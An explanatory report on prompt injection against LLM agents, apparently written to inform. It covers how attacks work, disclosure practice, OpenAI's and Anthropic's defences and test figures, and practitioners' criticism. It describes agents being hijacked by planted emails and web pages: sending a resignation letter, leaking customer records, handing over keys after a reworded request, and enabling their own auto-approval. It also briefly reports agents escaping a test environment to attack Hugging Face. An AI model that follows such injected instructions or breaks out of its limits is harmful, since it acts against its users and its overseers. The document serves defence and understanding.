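# How security practitioners and AI companies differ over prompt injection in AI agents

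## Prompt injection, AI agents and how software flaws are reported

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and produces text. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. When language models only answered questions, the usual result was an embarrassing reply. The attack became more dangerous once companies connected the models to mailboxes, web browsers and code repositories, because an attacker could then make a model take actions as well as produce text. Security practitioners and the companies that build these systems mostly agree that the attack works, but they disagree about what sort of problem it is and what anyone should do about it.

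### What an agent does

An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email or running code. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. The agent starts with a system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, and a request from the user. It may fetch material from a database, and it may reason in writing about the next step. The model then writes a tool call, a short text that names a tool and the settings to use. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the context, the accumulated text that the model reads before each step, and the loop repeats.

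An AI assistant with access to a user's mailbox and calendar may follow instructions that a stranger has emailed to the user. For example, a user asks for a summary of the morning's inbox, and the model calls the mail tool, which adds eleven messages to its context. One of them, from a stranger, tells whoever reads it to put lunch with the sender in the calendar for Friday. Because the context now contains that request and the model has a calendar tool, it books the lunch, although the user asked only for a summary. The stranger didn't need to steal a password or break into a server, because the assistant acted on the email with the user's own permissions. The same method would work for a harmful request, such as one to forward the latest message from the bank.

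The wording of an instruction is not enough to show whether it is an attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document with the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the line is content to summarize. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. The sender also matters, since an email asking for details of a stock market flotation may be routine from a colleague but an attack from anyone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains the distinction in terms of authority. A web page's author can decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine the task of a user whose agent reads it.

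### Who attacks whom

Three attacks go by overlapping names, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who the attacker is and who could be harmed.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who overrides the developer's instructions to the model through the application's normal input, and the developer is the victim. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, recorded an early case in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president unless he supported remote work.

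A jailbreak is a prompt that a user enters in their own session to make a model break the content rules set by its maker, for instance by answering a question it would normally refuse. Any harm usually falls on people outside the conversation.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the application. The attacker places the text in content the agent reads, such as a web page, email or code comment, and waits for somebody else's agent to come across it. The lunch invitation is an example. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat and foresaw email assistants as a route, including messages that would spread from one mailbox to the next. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that a third party mounts the attack and that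 in many cases the person harmed is the system's own user.

Not everyone defines these terms the same way. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. On his blog's "promptinjection" tag page, Willison also objected that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy classed jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack". The distinction matters in practice because a company's progress against jailbreaks is not evidence of progress against prompt injection, the attack that threatens its customers' mailboxes.

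### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name comes from an older attack. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases, and a carelessly written website builds those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the username box can then make the database run it. Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 because developers were building prompts in just this way, by gluing a user's text onto their own. (A Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had used the phrase four months earlier, as Willison later acknowledged.)

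SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it adds the text, so the text can only fill the placeholder and can't change the command. If someone enters a malicious command as a username, the database just searches for a user with that name.

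Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. He soon learned that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the two and that attacks in the data field still worked. Four days after the first post, he published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), writing that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought the two-channel solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture language models had at the time.

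The obstacle is how a model reads. Software splits all the text in the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next given everything before it. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email form a single sequence. Developers put markers between the parts, but as Wang and colleagues explain, the model still processes everything as one text, and untrusted passages can imitate trusted ones. Training can make a model favour the developer's words over the stranger's, but this is a tendency that an attacker can try to overcome, not a rule like the database's.

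On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published a warning against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, written by its technical director for platforms research, whom it identifies only as David C. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* says that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the two problems are alike and so expect a similar fix. NIST had also called the underlying flaws similar. David C grants that they look alike from outside, since in both cases a system executes data as an instruction. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce that difference, but he argues that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his view, filters, special training and markers around untrusted text are all attempts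 to add a distinction that the model lacks. He concludes that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection was. His argument is based on how current models work and does not prove that every future design must share the weakness, and he hedges it accordingly.

David C instead compares prompt injection to a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone without that authority. In the textbook case, a compiler, which translates code, had permission to update a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to store some output, and the compiler overwrote it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no repair of that kind removes the confusion.

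He therefore advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do. They should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the agent has, and should constrain the agent with conventional code that does not depend on the model's judgement. One rule he likes is that an agent reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the assistant could not have booked the lunch while it was reading the stranger's email. He also recommends logging what the agent does, distrusting any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection, and leaving LLMs out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Record reported that one of the people behind the privileges rule expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

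The NCSC post leaves aside another difference from SQL injection. A website never needs to treat a username as a command, so strict separation doesn't limit what it can do, but people do ask agents to follow the instructions in a configuration file or to deal with whatever an email requests. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective in existing tests because they suppress outside material, but fail in tasks where the agent needs that material to decide what to do. Even if instructions and data could be perfectly separated, somebody would still have to decide which outside instructions the user wants the agent to follow.

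### How a flaw normally becomes public

Security staff have an established routine for handling flaws in ordinary software, and much of the disagreement over AI agents is about how far it applies to them. The routine has handled at least some prompt injections. GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage code, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion thread closed to outsiders. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a database page on prompt injection as a general type of weakness, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-3303.

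The routine begins with a private report. An outsider known as joaxcar reported the GitLab flaw through the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. This secrecy helps users because most attackers do not learn of the flaw while the vendor works on it, but it also prevents users from protecting themselves during those weeks or months.

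The vendor's staff then triage the report by reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is a real flaw and finding the team responsible. Good triage puts dangerous flaws first. Triage is under strain because AI tools have made it easy to find flaws and even easier to write reports about them. In July 2026, more than 700 people registered for a CVE Program (2026) forum on the subject, where participants described duplicates, false positives and findings that a model had made up. Vendors now receive prompt injection reports alongside these.

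Staff then rate the severity, usually with CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on whether someone can attack over a network and how many conditions must be met first. The GitLab record lists a network attack of high complexity. Companies that maintain thousands of programs use the scores to decide what to patch first. The scale fits agents awkwardly because it has no separate entry for how often an attack works, such as one attempt in ten.

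The fix is the step that protects people, provided they install it. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. When an agent runs on the vendor's own servers, users may have nothing to install and may not notice the fix.

A CVE is a public identifier that lets users track and fix one specific software vulnerability. Because everyone uses the same name for the flaw, a customer can ask a supplier about it and a scanning tool can look for affected versions. The identifier does not indicate how urgent the flaw is. More than 530 organisations can assign CVEs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and many of them are vendors that cover their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the vendor normally gets the first chance to assign one. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not respond for 72 hours,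 a supervising body must decide whether to assign a CVE. Two other rules are relevant to agents: assigners may not reject a case solely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud, and they should issue a CVE whether or not a fix exists.

The security advisory is the vendor's public notice of a flaw, the affected versions and the remedy, which gives customers more to act on than an identifier alone. For an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, the useful part may be the dates, because customers can use them to check whether anything leaked before the repair. The last step is full publication, often a technical account by the person who found the flaw. Other vendors can use it to look for the same mistake and outsiders can use it to test the fix, but attackers can learn from it too.

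### Practitioners, vendors and labs

A practitioner is someone who finds, manages or defends against security flaws for a living, including independent researchers and the security staff of companies, even companies that sell AI. A lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models. A vendor is any company that sells a product built on a model, so a lab that sells an agent is also a vendor.

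These groups overlap a good deal. Several of the people who wrote *The Devil is in the Context* are both practitioners and vendor employees. They work at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products, and one of the six real attacks they analyse was on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The overlap may grow, as CISA, the US cyber defence agency, wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Both sides also have commercial interests. Labs and vendors want customers to trust their agents, and many practitioners sell tools or advice to customers who do not trust those agents.

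### Four questions

If prompt injection is a vulnerability, each working attack may qualify for the routine described above. A vendor that considers it a known property of language models, however, may close the report as expected behaviour. Members of the CVE system's AI working group also disagreed when surveyed about which AI flaws deserve an identifier, with results that the CVE Program (2025) called "surprisingly mixed".

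A vendor who announces a fix for prompt injection and a practitioner who calls the problem unfixable may both be right, because they may be talking about different things. GitLab closed one path by which an attacker could extract private text. David C is writing about the susceptibility of the model itself, which repairs like GitLab's don't change.

The likelihood of an attack depends partly on how many people are trying it on real users, which researchers can't learn from how often it succeeds in tests. The harm depends on what the agent can access. The same injected sentence could spoil a summary in one product and empty a mailbox in another.

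In the case of the lunch invitation, the lab could train the model to be warier of requests in email, the vendor could block access to the calendar while the assistant reads mail from strangers, or the user could choose not to connect a calendar. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the program's AI working group held that most problems arise in the applications and comparatively few in the models, which would put most of the work on vendors. But a vendor that buys its model from a lab cannot retrain it, and users can turn off access only where the vendor provides that option.

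## What AI companies and security practitioners say in public

OpenAI and the security researchers who criticise its agents agree in public that nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely, but they disagree about how to respond. OpenAI releases agents with warnings and keeps improving their defences. Some critics want companies to block these agents, and others would allow them only with much tighter limits on what they can access.

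### OpenAI's warnings, from Atlas to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser built around its chatbot, on 21 October 2025. In agent mode, the chatbot could click, type and move between pages for the user, including on sites where the user was logged in. Most of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes uses for the browser, such as ordering the ingredients for a dinner party. Further down, OpenAI warned that hidden instructions in a web page or email could mislead the agent into stealing data from the user's accounts or doing things the user never intended. OpenAI had spent thousands of hours attacking its own agent but told users that "our safeguards will not stop every attack that emerges". It advised them to weigh the trade-offs, monitor the agent and consider keeping it logged out.

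Agent mode also came with a shorter warning, quoted in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025): "there is always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had advised against using ChatGPT agent for sensitive tasks, according to The Decoder. So OpenAI disclosed the risk but said little about how its defences worked. Willison wrote at the launch that the risks felt "insurmountably high" and that the main defence seemed to be the user watching the agent at all times. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* pointed out that Anthropic asked much the same of people who used Claude for Chrome, its own browser agent.

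The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). He said OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, built systems to detect and block attacks, and set up a team process for responding quickly to new ones. He also said that users could run the agent logged out, and that a "watch mode" would pause it on sensitive sites if they looked away.

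Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, answered Stuckey point by point. He liked the rapid response, because OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users and shorten the time each one works. He also liked logged-out mode, since an agent without access to an account can't act in it. He had little faith in training and filters, because a determined attacker keeps trying until something gets through, so "in application security 99% is a failing grade". When he tried watch mode on GitHub and an online banking site, Atlas carried on working after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick trial, and OpenAI may not have classed both sites as sensitive, but listed safeguards still need this kind of testing.

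Two months later, on 22 December, OpenAI published its best-known statement on the subject, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its own browser agent. The model proposes a hostile text, and a simulator returns the agent's likely actions and its reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. The model then revises the text and tries again. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The updated agent spotted the planted email and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

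OpenAI concluded that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it was optimistic that finding attacks early and training against them could keep reducing the risk to real users. It gave much less support for the second claim, publishing no success rates from before and after the update and no count of attacks on users. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan (*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025) that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users at that point.

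In February 2026 OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, described in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It uses ordinary software to switch off or limit features through which data could leave, and does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Web browsing, for instance, uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI meant the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and wrote that it was "not necessary for most users". In June the company began to offer it on personal accounts.

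Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode, so users who choose OpenAI's strictest protection against prompt injection in ChatGPT can't use the agent. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a flaw in how ChatGPT previewed web code. The flaw, since patched, had let crafted content get around Lockdown Mode's restrictions and extract chat data.

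For other users, OpenAI put "Elevated Risk" labels on features whose dangers the industry had not yet fully addressed, such as internet access for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI wrote that "some users may be comfortable taking on these risks" and thought they should be able to choose. It plans to remove each label once its defences are good enough for general use.

OpenAI warned users much less prominently when it launched its next big agent, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026. The agent can work for hours across a customer's email, files and chat channels, and it can run on a schedule while the user is away. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), did not mention prompt injection. In it, the company assured users that they remained in control, listed settings for administrators and described "auto-review", in which its most advanced models check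 important actions before they happen. These defences are relevant, but the announcement did not explain what they were for to readers who had never heard of the attack.

OpenAI still warned users elsewhere. In late November 2026, its help page *Understanding prompt injections* still advised them to avoid very broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes a hijacking easier. In the July announcement, OpenAI invited customers to hand over "entire workflows with a single request". The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since a request can cover a whole workflow and still be precise. But the help page advises users to delegate narrowly, and a new customer is more likely to see the announcement, which encourages them to delegate more. Because companies write launch pages to sell products, the pages are poor evidence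 of what the security staff believe, though better evidence of what customers hear.

Simon Willison tried OpenAI's new product, ChatGPT Work, in August 2026 and called it "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful". According to *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), news.baeke.info's summary of his post, he found that it had unrestricted internet access and that OpenAI had not explained how it resists prompt injection. The documentation was so thin that he had to ask the agent for a list of its 223 tools. He had made a similar complaint about Atlas ten months earlier.

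OpenAI retired Atlas at about the same time and moved its browser agent into ChatGPT, where it gained new abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the change as a reshuffle, and OpenAI gave no security reason for it in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI now advertises downloads as a feature of the successor, though at the Atlas launch it had listed the agent's inability to download files among its safeguards.

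### Black Hat 2025 and the comparison with the 1990s

Black Hat is an annual security conference in Las Vegas where researchers show how they broke into systems. Several speakers there in August 2025 thought that AI companies were repeating old mistakes. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) covered three of the talks.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, opened his talk with the last slide from his talk the year before and asked whether things were better. "Well, they've changed — but they're not better," he answered. His colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer service agent modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey used. Sharbat sent it emails, and it sent back customer records without anyone at the receiving end clicking on anything. Because he attacked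 a replica, the demonstration shows that such an agent can leak data, not that McKinsey lost any. The Zenity team also showed attacks on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Salesforce's Einstein and Cursor, a programming tool. Cursor at first refused to hand over secret keys, then complied when a researcher reworded the request.

Microsoft treated Sharbat's attack as a flaw, blocked the prompts he had used and paid him a bounty. But Cursor told Zenity that the problem was a known issue, that connections to outside tools were inherently risky and that users should adjust their settings. Bargury wasn't satisfied with Microsoft's answer either, because an attacker can reword the blocked prompts. "AI guardrails are soft," he said, and he recommended "hard boundaries", meaning limits that the agent cannot cross whatever the model outputs. The people who found the flaws made these replies public, so the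 vendors might describe them differently.

Bargury told the audience "it's the '90s all over again," with "so many opportunities" for attackers. Nathan Hamiel and Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security made the same comparison in a talk about AI coding tools. Hamiel said old vulnerabilities were coming back because the field was full of bad security practices. In one case, the Kudelski researchers had stolen secrets, including private cryptographic keys, through a since-patched flaw in CodeRabbit, a code review tool. Hamiel also criticised companies for giving one general-purpose AI access to everything, when a specialised one would need much less.

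This version of the comparison is less gloomy than it sounds, because vendors know how to correct exposed credentials and excessive permissions. Doing so would limit the damage from prompt injection even if the models stayed as vulnerable to it as they are now. Hamiel overstated his case when he said that AI makers "provide no way to report vulnerabilities", since Microsoft had just paid a bounty for one.

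Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang of Nvidia, a chipmaker that profits from AI as much as any company, gave some of the bluntest advice. Harang told developers to "assume prompt injection" and design their systems as if the model were vulnerable. He said they should expect an attacker to be able to use anything the model can see, and trust nothing an agent produces after hostile text has entered it. The NCSC gave similar advice four months later.

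### Rehberger's month of bugs

In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". Willison (2025) summarised the first fifteen in *The Summer of Johann*. They covered ten products or product families, including ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's coding agent Jules and a coding agent called Devin. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin and found that it had no protection against hostile text containing instructions to run commands.

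In many of the reports, the agent could read private data and send it out, often through a channel the vendor had not realized could be used that way. Claude Code, for example, asked the user to approve most commands, but some of the few it had pre-approved could send data to an outsider. In other cases the agent could change its own settings. GitHub Copilot could turn on automatic approval for itself and then run an attacker's commands without asking the user. That flaw received a CVE, as did one in Cursor. At least one report, on an Anthropic tool for handling files, concerned an ordinary programming error in how the tool checked folder names.

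Rehberger privately reported the problems before he published them. Vendors fixed some, but in what Willison called "an alarming number of cases" they had not done so within 90 or 120 days. Willison suspected that fixing most of the remaining problems would have made the products much less useful. If he is right, neglect alone does not explain the delays. He concluded that some of these systems were "simply insecure as designed".

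The series is better evidence of how widespread such flaws were in the summer of 2025 than a single demonstration would be. But Rehberger chose the products, and the series doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Conferences are even more selective, since a researcher who tried for months to hijack an agent and failed would have trouble getting a slot at Black Hat. The talks therefore show that attacks are possible, but not how many attempts failed.

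Many of the speakers also sell defences. Brave, which disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser Comet and warned that all such browsers are vulnerable, makes a competing browser. These commercial interests are a reason to be wary of their forecasts and recommendations, but they matter less for the demonstrations, which vendors can reproduce.

### From blocking attacks to containing them

The attacks continued in 2026. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet. By then, practitioners were talking less about how to block such attacks and more about what an agent could do after one succeeded.

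Ariel Fogel made that case the same month at Infosecurity Europe, a trade conference. He contributes to OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, and works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because a model reads everything as one sequence, the reason David C had given. Fogel also said companies were "deploying agents faster than they can govern them".

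Fogel also criticized some measures that other practitioners recommend. Lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In other attacks, the agent's own output had changed the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Rehberger's reports on Claude Code and GitHub Copilot had described very similar failures.

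Fogel also had reservations about two popular rules of thumb. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent only two of these in a session unless a human approves its actions. Fogel thought both rules helped limit damage, but he cited research in which attacks worked with only two of the three present. For example, an agent that can't send anything out could still delete files. He wanted companies to add monitoring fast enough to stop an agent mid-attack, short-lived credentials and a record of which agent did what.

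At Black Hat and its sister event, DEF CON, in August 2026, prompt injection competed for attention with newer worries. SC Media UK's *AI agents and cybersecurity threats dominate discussions at Black Hat*, a digest of reporting by The Register, identified the main concern as agents that leave their intended bounds on their own, and it did not mention prompt injection. OpenAI's staff described in detail one such case, in which the company's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents can do this without being tricked. Strict limits on permissions and network access help against both this problem and prompt injection, which may be one reason speakers now emphasize containment so much.

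David Weston of Microsoft made a version of that argument that many of the company's critics could have agreed with. In Tony Anscombe's summary for WeLiveSecurity, *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Weston said that agents log in, use tools and inherit permissions as employees do, but without the oversight and rules that make employees accountable. Anscombe works for the security company ESET. Alissa Abdullah, deputy chief security officer at Mastercard, made a complaint similar to Hamiel's from the year before, that organisations were racing to be first with AI while "still dealing with baseline problems" they had never cleaned up.

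Commercial interests were easy to see at the 2026 conference. SiliconANGLE's *Prompt injection technology in focus for Menlo Security* (2026), an item about a company that sells security products, presented monitoring and policy enforcement as a way "to stop attacks without slowing adoption". The NCSC had told buyers to be suspicious of that kind of promise. Freestone's *15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026* (2026) built its list around a survey by Kiteworks, another security vendor. People who follow such events through the trade press therefore learn about the threat partly from companies that sell defenses against it. Jeff Moss, the founder of Black Hat, was more modest in his 2025 keynote. He asked who felt they really understood what was going on and answered "Nobody", according to SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025).

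### Is a hijacked agent like a deceived employee?

OpenAI increasingly explains prompt injection by comparing it to social engineering, which means deceiving people instead of breaking into their computers. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by OpenAI's Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, sets out the comparison most fully. Early attacks planted blunt orders in web pages, but newer models often ignore such orders. Attackers responded with messages that look like normal office correspondence and give the agent a plausible reason to comply. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI that worked in half of the tests with a particular user request.

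Shadwell and Spânu argue that a filter placed in front of the agent will usually miss such a message, because it would have to recognise a lie, often without knowing the background. They suggest treating the agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to succeed, so it caps the refunds. In ChatGPT, software checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

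The comparison is a good guide to engineering. It explains why attackers adapt and why no list of forbidden phrases will keep up with them. It leads OpenAI to give much the same advice as Harang and David C, who started from the assumption that the model can't be trusted. It also shows that a permanent problem needn't be hopeless, since companies still use email although some of their staff will always fall for fraudulent messages.

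The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the product. People can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models, so on this view the comparison shifts responsibility to users or suggests that some failures are acceptable because humans fail too.

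Part of this objection is weak, because OpenAI can train its model to resist manipulation, much as an employer trains staff, and its December post was about doing so. The point about responsibility is stronger. Unlike someone who falls for a phishing email, the user who asked for an out-of-office reply and got a resignation letter made no mistake. Training in how to spot scams would not have helped, because the user might never have seen the email.

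Agents also differ from human assistants in ways that affect security. Willison would lend a trusted friend his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system would not. A very large number of people also use copies of the same model, so an attacker can practise on a private account and then use whatever works against strangers. This is harder to do with human employees, who differ from one another. The uniformity also helps the defender, because OpenAI can retrain the model once and protect everyone.

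Shadwell and Spânu recommend asking what controls a human would have in the agent's position and then building those. Few employers would give a new assistant full access to a manager's email and bank account on the first day while strangers could send the assistant instructions. By OpenAI's own test, a browser agent should start with narrow access and get more only when a task requires it. OpenAI offered and recommended a logged-out mode in Atlas, but following its test would mean making that mode the default.

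In October 2025, Stuckey also compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said that everyone needed to understand responsible use. Willison replied that ordinary users never really learned to avoid viruses. He added that phones have been better protected because they tightly restrict what software can do.

### Whether to warn, restrict or wait

The two sides are hard to tell apart by what they call the problem. OpenAI calls it a "long-term AI security challenge" but also promises to patch vulnerabilities. Eriksen, one of its critics, said one could even argue that prompt injection is "a feature, not a bug", since an agent is useful because it responds to what it reads. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2025) described the same tension in Atlas. The agent can help because it sees every open tab, but a malicious shopping page could exploit that to collect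 details from a medical site in another tab.

AI companies and security practitioners differ more over what counts as progress. OpenAI reports a new class of attack, trains against it and counts that as a reduction in risk. Bargury judges such an update by whether a reworded attack still works. By that standard, most of these updates achieve little, even if they make attacks slower and more expensive.

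The disagreement over likelihood has a similar cause. Shadwell and Spânu wrote that most of the attacks they knew of against ChatGPT failed because the model refused. That may well be true, although OpenAI can't count the attacks it never noticed. Their claim describes the average attack, while Willison worries about a skilled attacker who picks one victim and keeps trying. The average attack matters more to someone who uses an agent to fill a shopping basket, but a company whose agent can read its unpublished accounts has more reason to worry about the skilled attacker.

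Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, gave the strictest advice. Its analysts warned companies to ban AI browsers, ITPro reported. A ban is simple and works against this particular risk, but it gives up all the benefits, and employees may use the browsers anyway. Harang, Hamiel and Fogel would restrict agents instead. Willison went further for some systems, writing in 2022 that perhaps they "should not be built at all" until somebody finds a dependable defence. In 2025 he observed that the industry had built them anyway. He uses agents himself, including coding agents that browse the web without access to his accounts.

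OpenAI holds that adults can decide for themselves whether to accept the risk, provided the company tells them about it and gives them controls. There is a good case for this, because many tasks involve little that an attacker would want, people accept comparable risks when they use email, and a company learns things from real use that it would not learn in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges on its Lockdown Mode help page that the extra protection removes some useful features, and many people would reasonably decline it.

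The argument depends on users being able to judge the risk, and Willison thinks this is "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". Someone deciding whether to let an agent into a mailbox would need to know how often attacks succeed and who is attempting them, and OpenAI's warnings include neither. Other people also bear the risk, because an agent that leaks a mailbox exposes messages from friends, patients or clients who never saw a warning and had no setting to change.

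## Measured attack success: company tests and outside attackers

Anthropic publishes figures on how often attacks on its agents succeed, and in the summer of 2026 some of them reached zero. Within three weeks of the best-known zero result, two outside researchers had hijacked the same product in more than half of their recorded attempts. Both results can be correct because Anthropic's figure is an average over attacks prepared in advance, while the researchers tested attacks built for that product.

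### What goes into an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. To measure it, testers build scenarios that each combine a task for the agent, content it will read along the way and an action the attacker wants. In the lunch invitation example, the task would be to summarise the inbox, and the attack would succeed if the agent added a lunch to the calendar. Testers run each scenario several times because a model may act differently each time it reads the same text.

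The measured success rate depends heavily on who writes the attacks and whether they can try again. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static attacks, which testers write beforehand and insert once, from iterative ones, in which the attacker watches what the agent does and rewrites the text for the next attempt. Static attacks are easy to run and let testers compare several models on identical material, but real attackers can rewrite an email that didn't work.

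Testers also choose the setting and the safeguards. Depending on these choices, Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, could be used to call it safe or unsafe. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

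An agent may also have a low attack success rate because it has become less useful. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence is hard to hijack, but it also fails at ordinary tasks such as summarising an inbox. In one study, He and colleagues trained Llama-8B, a small open model, to imitate its own correct behaviour while reading hostile text. Its success rate on ordinary tasks with no attack present fell from about 40% to 15 or 16%. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary work the agent still completes.

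### The scores in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a lab's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's cards show clear progress during 2026. Claude Fable 5 was released in June. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that went through the model's card, listed a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

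Anthropic also uses an outside test by Gray Swan, a security company, that gives attackers 15 attempts. They succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, included a test of browser agents in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder pointed out that this result held only with an additional safeguard, auto mode, switched on.

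In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it included. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so they better measure the model's own resistance. In the same group of tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared, so a model can get better at resisting prompt injection while getting worse at refusing malicious requests.

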